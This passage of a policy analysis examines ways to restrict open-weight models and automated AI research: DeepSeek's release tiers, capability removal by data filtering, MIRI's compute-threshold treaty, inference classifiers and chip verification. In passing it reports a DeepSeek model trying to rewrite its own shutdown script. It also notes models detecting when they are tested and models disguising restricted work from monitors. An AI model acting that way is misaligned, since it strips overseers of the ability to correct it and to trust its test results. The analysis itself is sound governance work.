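|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, weaker than leading closed ones | Risk analysis, mitigations, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as leading closed models | Documented evidence of a safety margin below the company's red lines, as well as committee approval |

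The tiers are based on the sensible principle that publishing a model adds little risk if a better one is already available. But whenever Moonshot or Alibaba publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can release an equally strong one with less scrutiny, so the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

The policy would also usefully complement a frontier-only ban. If the ban stopped American labs from improving their models, DeepSeek's would eventually catch up and enter L3, where the policy's strictest rules apply. Those rules would therefore take effect at about the point where open-weight models began to offer a way around the ban. However, they would only govern what DeepSeek published, so the company could still use an L3 model for its own research.

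DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the top tier. It sensibly tests the model without the filters that surround the hosted version. A week earlier, testers at Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and 12% with them. But removing filters is a milder test than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, which retrains the model, as an outsider could.

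A "self-improvement" test classed under loss of control may also miss the kind of model that would undermine a ban. The test might look for an AI that secretly improves itself, and an obedient model that does excellent research for whoever downloads it could appear safe on such a test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose risk framework DeepSeek draws on, similarly tests for "uncontrolled" autonomous AI research.

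DeepSeek's policy is new, and there are few signs that other Chinese developers test their models for skill at AI research. Antipov's article about Chinese models, *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Governments aren't testing for this skill either. The White House review covers hacking ability, and even Amodei's proposed tests leave out AI research.

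### Building models that are bad at AI research

An agreement could require developers to train only models that can't do AI research. For an international halt, Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a ceiling on benchmarks of AI research. Inspectors would classify the training data as code or non-code and then test the model, including after fine-tuning it to bring out hidden skills.

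The 5% cap is stricter than current practice but would still allow a lot of code. Meta reported that about 17% of Llama 3's training text was code. A 5% share of that model's 15.6 trillion tokens would be 780 billion tokens, compared with about a trillion used to train StarCoder, a dedicated coding model from 2023. A developer could also stay under the cap by adding more ordinary text rather than removing code. The rule's drafters would also have to decide whether to count the code that a model writes and learns from during reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in coding.

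The restrictions would therefore depend mostly on the benchmark ceiling, which has measurement problems. On TasteVal, the test described earlier of how well models choose experiments, a ceiling at a compute multiplier of 0.5 would have allowed Kimi K3, at 0.45, and blocked GLM-5.3, at 0.59. But their 95% intervals run from 0.31 to 0.71 and from 0.33 to 1.49, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two. Scher admits that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes low scores harder to trust.

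Both limits would also ruin ordinary coding tools, since an agent needs the same skills to repair an online shop's payment page as to repair a training script. A model too weak at programming to write kernels or keep a training run going would also be too weak for most of the work that software companies now pay for. The limits would also do some damage outside programming, since training on code seems to improve models' general reasoning.

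Scher proposes this for a world that has already decided to halt AI progress, where people could keep using existing models. The restriction would be more bearable there because programmers would still have Claude and Kimi. But outsiders would still have Kimi too. To take it from them, governments would need to control what chips may run, which would also take it from programmers.

A narrower option is to preserve a model's coding ability and remove only its knowledge of AI research, by filtering machine-learning papers and model-training code out of its data. The model would still be good at web development but would have little knowledge of how to train a transformer. This would sacrifice less of the model's usefulness than restricting coding in general, but it would make the model useless to the many people who use machine learning for ordinary work such as predicting sales or reading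 medical scans.

### Whether removed skills stay removed

The easiest ways to remove a skill from a model are the least effective. Refusal training leaves the skill intact, so users can easily undo the training. "Unlearning", which means training a finished model to forget something, tends to hide knowledge more than erase it. In mid-2026, Scher judged that data filtering, unlearning and refusal training all have significant robustness problems.

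Filtering data before training has been the most effective safeguard against attempts to restore a capability through further training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on that subject, performing more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. The filtering didn't reduce their other abilities. However, the models could still use the missing information when given it, for example through a search tool.

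Another approach is to train the network so that risky knowledge collects in one part of it, which the developer deletes before release. Anthropic's statement describes research on this kind of modular training as promising for open weights. Shilov and colleagues tried a related method on a small model in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after a standard unlearning method.

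These results are encouraging for biology, but AI research is a much harder case. Instructions for making a pathogen are a small body of knowledge, fairly separate from the rest of what a model learns. Skill at AI research is mostly programming, mathematics and careful reasoning, which developers want to keep. A filter could remove facts about machine learning, but those facts are in public papers, which an outsider could put in the agent's context or let the agent search for.

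Hacking is somewhere in between, and developers have begun to remove it from released models. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did well on AISI's simulated networks after Moonshot removed hacking data, probably because a model that is good at programming can hack fairly well even with little training in hacking. It's hard to say how much the removal achieved without knowing how the unfiltered version would have done. MiniMax has restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new M4 model and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

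Tamper resistance is also a matter of degree. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one H100 at 40% of its maximum speed. That would deter a casual user, but a group with eight H100s could train the same model on a thousand times as much text in about six weeks. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take far longer. An attacker might run out of material on biological threats, which is scarce, but there are hundreds of billions of tokens of public code. An outsider who needed more training text on AI research for a deliberately weakened model could also use Kimi K3.1 Pro to write it.

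## Restricting chips, their uses and research

A downloaded model needs chips to run, so a government that can't recall the weights could try to control the hardware instead. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI can't do without it. The chips are also expensive and come from only a few factories, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Both chip-backed plans, the draft treaty and Plan A, depend on these properties. But better algorithms let people do more with the same chips, so the plans also need a policy on research. The draft treaty would ban a lot of AI research, while Plan A would let it continue and make nearly all of it public.

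### Thresholds in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that governments register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would exceed the threshold by accident. In April 2026 MIRI extended the proposal to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

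Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Someone with a few dozen chips might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The draft also limits training runs by the total FLOP they use:

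- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval and nobody monitors the run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government has to submit the code and data in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP is prohibited.

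An earlier version of the draft, on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, let a developer go ahead if the international regulator didn't reply or ask for more time within 30 days. Under the current text, either country's inspectors can block a run by withholding their signature.

The limit on further training is a response to open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models that are already public, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. The limit is fairly generous. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, which activates 37 billion parameters per token, it allows

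10²³ / (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or 450 billion. That is more than 20 times what the makers of Olmo 3 used at the comparable stage. The need for approval above 10²² FLOP would probably restrict developers more, because inspectors would only allow techniques on an approved list.

### What outsiders could still do

A cluster that holds Kimi K3 at four bits per parameter would have to be registered. The weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, which is over the memory limit, and storing them takes at least 18 H100s, which is over the computing limit. A small group could still rent access to the model in a declared data centre, but inspectors could monitor the group's work there.

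Smaller models, such as gpt-oss-120b and the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, are well below both limits.

A small group could also train a good deal without oversight. If eight H100s each run at 40% of a maximum 10¹⁵ operations a second, they reach the first training threshold in

10²² / (8 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 36 days. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, and on those assumptions it would take 15 days. The threshold applies to each run separately, so even at the slower speed the group could complete ten runs of this size a year. Most research experiments are much smaller.

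| Activity | Scale | Under the chip and training rules |
|---|---|---|
| Running gpt-oss-120b | 1 H100 | No registration |
| Running Qwen3 235B at four bits | 2 H100s | No registration |
| One PostTrainBench attempt | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | No oversight |
| Experiments behind about half of past innovations | Up to 10²¹ FLOP | No oversight |
| Running Kimi K3 at four bits | 1,400 GB, at least 18 H100s | Registration and monitoring |
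| Training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The chip rules would therefore stop small groups from privately running the best open model, and stop anyone from openly training a new one at the frontier. They would do little to prevent small experiments with weaker models.

Those experiments could gradually make the thresholds too loose. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in about two and a half years a single H100 could do training that takes 16 today (log 16 / log 3 ≈ 2.5). IFP thinks the improvement may be at least tenfold a year; at tenfold, it would take about 14 months. Either way, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting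 research as well as chips.

### Which research the draft would restrict

The current text restricts research on training general-purpose AI if it would greatly advance capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing needed. It also restricts the design of better AI chips, better ways to make them, and training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. An international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

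The earlier list on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was broader. It covered any improvement to frontier training methods that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use. It also covered all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

Karpathy's autoresearch experiment shows how much the rule's wording matters. His agent's 20 changes sped up a small language model's training by 11%. The earlier list could easily cover that, if the same changes worked on frontier models. The current text probably wouldn't, because an 11% gain isn't dramatic. But if gains of that size compounded fully, ten or eleven of them would produce a threefold improvement, which is a typical year of algorithmic progress. The current text is narrower and leaves far more ordinary research alone, but it could miss the incremental progress that coding agents are good at.

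Enforcement would begin with the people who have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Governments could interview them, track where they work, and reward colleagues who report violations. Automated research makes enforcement much harder, because someone without those skills can start a coding agent and leave it running. In his later paper on verification, Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But he adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

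### Monitoring declared chips

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on research, several of which apply to chips their owners have declared.

Inspectors could review the code for large training runs and look for methods that weren't known before the agreement. An automated reviewer could do most of this without showing a company's secrets to foreign inspectors. This would work best against established developers. If Moonshot invented a better training method, it would need a large cluster to build its next model, and the reviewers would see the method there. Scher admits that a secret project could develop a method on undeclared chips and use it on those same chips. Code review would only keep the project from using the world's biggest clusters.

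Classifiers could also monitor inference by reading users' prompts and the models' answers and tool use, and flagging anything that looked like restricted research. AI companies already run classifiers to catch other prohibited uses, so Scher expects that adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the classifiers had checked everything would be much harder. Users, or the models themselves, might also disguise the work. And because inference takes relatively few chips, the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

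Even an honest user's code could be hard to classify, because a company that trains a model to predict its sales uses much of the same code as a researcher who trains a language model. The classifier would have to infer the code's purpose, often from a small part of a long project.

The strictest option is to let chips run only approved models. A list of banned models would be risky, since testers can't prove that a model is unable to do research, so Scher leans towards a list of permitted ones. But current ways of making a model safe enough for the list, such as filtering its training data, aren't yet robust. The chips would also have to prove which model they were running, which is difficult when the hardware and software are proprietary. The closest precedent is the technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor track record.

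### Data centres that nobody has declared

All of these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Scher concludes that unknown data centres are the hardest problem, because a secret project could use one both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas.

Inspectors' chances of finding such a data centre depend on its size. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight. Kimi K3 needs about 24 H100s to run comfortably. The treaty would require owners to register any cluster that could run the best open models, but inspectors might never find one whose owner ignored the rule.

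He therefore relies on more traditional ways of detecting secret projects, mainly whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These methods seem more promising against a covert state project, in which many people would have to keep the secret, than against two people with a server.

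Open-weight models make the problem worse, as Scher and colleagues partly anticipated in their draft. When they wrote it, they judged that existing AI didn't obviously seem capable enough for inference alone to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so they concentrated on training, which is easier to monitor. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would also need more invasive controls on inference. Kimi K3 can already do some useful research, such as improving small models, though it is far from automating the whole process. If open models keep improving before an agreement begins, governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they build it.

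### Plan A's public research

Like the draft treaty, Plan A aims to put nearly all AI chips under joint American and Chinese inspection. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. But research would continue, and the public could watch it.

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes separating data centres that develop models from those that serve customers. Nearly everything researchers did in the development centres would be public, including code, training methods and experimental results. Anyone could buy computing time there to run their own experiments. AI systems that do AI research would have to run in these centres, under special controls. The customer centres could run only approved models, and most ordinary use would stay private.

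The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers. Open-weight developers usually do the reverse, publishing the weights and keeping much of their training methods to themselves. Keeping the weights secret would prevent a repeat of Kimi K3's release, in which anyone could download a model close to the frontier, but publishing the methods would give outsiders much better instructions for building or improving one.

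That is the main objection to public research. It would help covert projects, and a small group could apply new post-training methods to a copy of Kimi that it already had. The AI Futures Project accepts that algorithms would probably leak, and gives very rough estimates of how much progress would get out under different rules:

| Rule | Progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
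| Researchers work in secure sites but can go home, and only approved reports come out | 47% |
| Researchers stay on site and can't communicate with the outside | 14% |

Good ideas are often short enough to memorise, so secrecy would achieve much less than one might expect unless the researchers rarely left the data centre.

The plan's main defence is its slowdown in algorithmic research. If official research improved efficiency threefold a year and 67% of that progress leaked, measured on a logarithmic scale, outsiders' methods would improve by a factor of 3^0.67, or about 2.1, each year. Secure sites would lower this factor to about 1.7. Slowing official progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, with all research still public, would lower it to about 1.3. If the project's guesses are roughly right, slowing research this much would hold outsiders back more than secure sites would, but less than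 keeping researchers on site with no outside contact, which would lower the factor to about 1.2.

The project also thinks bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects. Regulators who can't see the research have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. Public research would let academics and rival companies check safety claims. It would also give companies less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors could copy them immediately.

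A staff member at the evaluator METR makes a similar case from experience in *Total research transparency would be nice*. When METR investigated the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see all the information. If the research were public, outsiders could check directly whether a company was following a rule, and the rule wouldn't have to anticipate every loophole. But the staff member concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A more limited system of outside auditors is more likely.

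Making research public is reasonable if nearly all chips are under inspection, because most outsiders then lack the hardware to exploit what they read. It would be much riskier under a frontier-only ban, because Moonshot and DeepSeek could apply every published idea at scale, with no limit on the models they built.

### What broad control would cost

The surveillance in Scher's catalogue includes whistleblowers, code review, monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where they can't bring their phones, lie detectors, and sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Most of this would affect a fairly small group of specialists, whereas classifying inference would affect almost everyone who uses AI. Nearly all large clusters would be declared, so software would read most of what people typed into chatbots and coding tools. Scher would have it pass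 cases to a human only when necessary. Plan A is less intrusive here because it would let companies keep no record of ordinary conversations with models behind the frontier.

Scher warns that bad actors could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A small change to its instructions could turn a classifier that detects training code into one that detects criticism of the government. Scher and colleagues think that narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries would reduce the risk. They argue that the current path is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power.

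That argument is weaker than it looks because it compares the treaty with a future in which someone builds superintelligence and controls it, and Scher and colleagues doubt that developers are on track to do this. Their stronger argument is that the alternative to the treaty may be human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is very low has little reason to accept new surveillance powers to avoid it.

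Research restrictions could also do a lot of damage to legitimate science. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they would keep the restrictions narrow. But as Scher acknowledges, it is hard to predict what a project will lead to. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on machine translation. Under the draft, a translation project might have looked like permitted work on an application until it produced the most important advance in the field. A cautious regulator would respond by controlling more applied research, and cautious universities might avoid the area altogether.

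The closest American precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works privately. It is still uncertain whether the rule is constitutional. The Supreme Court might have decided in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. A similar rule for machine learning would affect far more people, because the field is much larger and much of its work is already public.

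Both plans would also concentrate power. In the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of the ruling council, and each could veto decisions about which methods and training runs to allow. Countries that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips. Plan A would spread AI among more companies and countries because all of them could use the published algorithms, but two governments would still control the hardware. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that if the deal collapsed, chips made after it began would be destroyed, possibly with kill switches controlled by the rival country. That would discourage cheating, but it would also let each government damage an economy that had come to depend on AI.

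### The case for narrower steps

IFP wants the government to prepare for restrictions but not adopt them yet. It proposes five tests for any measure taken now. The measure should address only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be safe. It also shouldn't penalise cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is likely to be misused. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would struggle with the test of being worthwhile either way, because it would be extremely expensive if their fears proved wrong. It would also struggle with the test about misuse of the regulator.

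IFP argues, in part, that better verification technology would make a milder agreement possible. A reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. With better technology, governments could limit the most dangerous research and leave other work in the same building alone. IFP also fears that if a crisis came before anyone had prepared, politicians would resort to crude measures such as banning new data centres.

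IFP therefore wants government and industry to build these tools together. Its proposals include shared test hardware, a data centre designed for verification, and a competition in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheats. A single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, too much for most university laboratories.

It would also have the US Commerce Department build a registry of AI chips from manufacturers' sales records, while intelligence agencies tracked large foreign clusters. Sales records alone wouldn't show who was using the chips. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. A useful registry would also need information from cloud companies.

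None of this would stop an outsider from running an automated research pipeline today. The registry still seems worth starting early, because inspectors under a later agreement would need to know where the chips had gone. Scher and colleagues point out that waiting makes chips harder to track, since more of them spread around the world in the meantime.

### Which tools are ready

Governments could begin much of the human side of verification immediately, but most of the technology for monitoring chips needs more work.

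| Tool | State of development |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards, interviews and ordinary intelligence work | Ready |
| Signed statements from employees that no banned research is under way | Ready, but weak against a competent cheat |
| On-site inspectors, or switching chips off | Possible now, but intrusive |
| Automated review of research code | Similar tools find bugs, but would need adapting |
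| Classifiers for inference | In use inside companies, but hard to prove complete to inspectors |
| Meters that infer a chip's work from its power use | Immature |
| Rerunning a sample of the work to check the owner's declaration | Immature |
| Proof of which data a developer used for training | Needs further research |
| Tamper-resistant controls built into chips | Two to five years away in late 2025 |

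Estimates of how long the whole system would take to build vary. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, estimates that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort. Its approach would need special-purpose hardware in each data centre and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to check results without revealing secrets. Scher and colleagues think engineers could get weaker chip controls working within months, though a capable state might defeat those controls.

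IFP says that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. If leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic are right that full automation of AI research will come by 2028, and governments wait for secure chips, the controls could easily arrive after the models they were meant to restrict.
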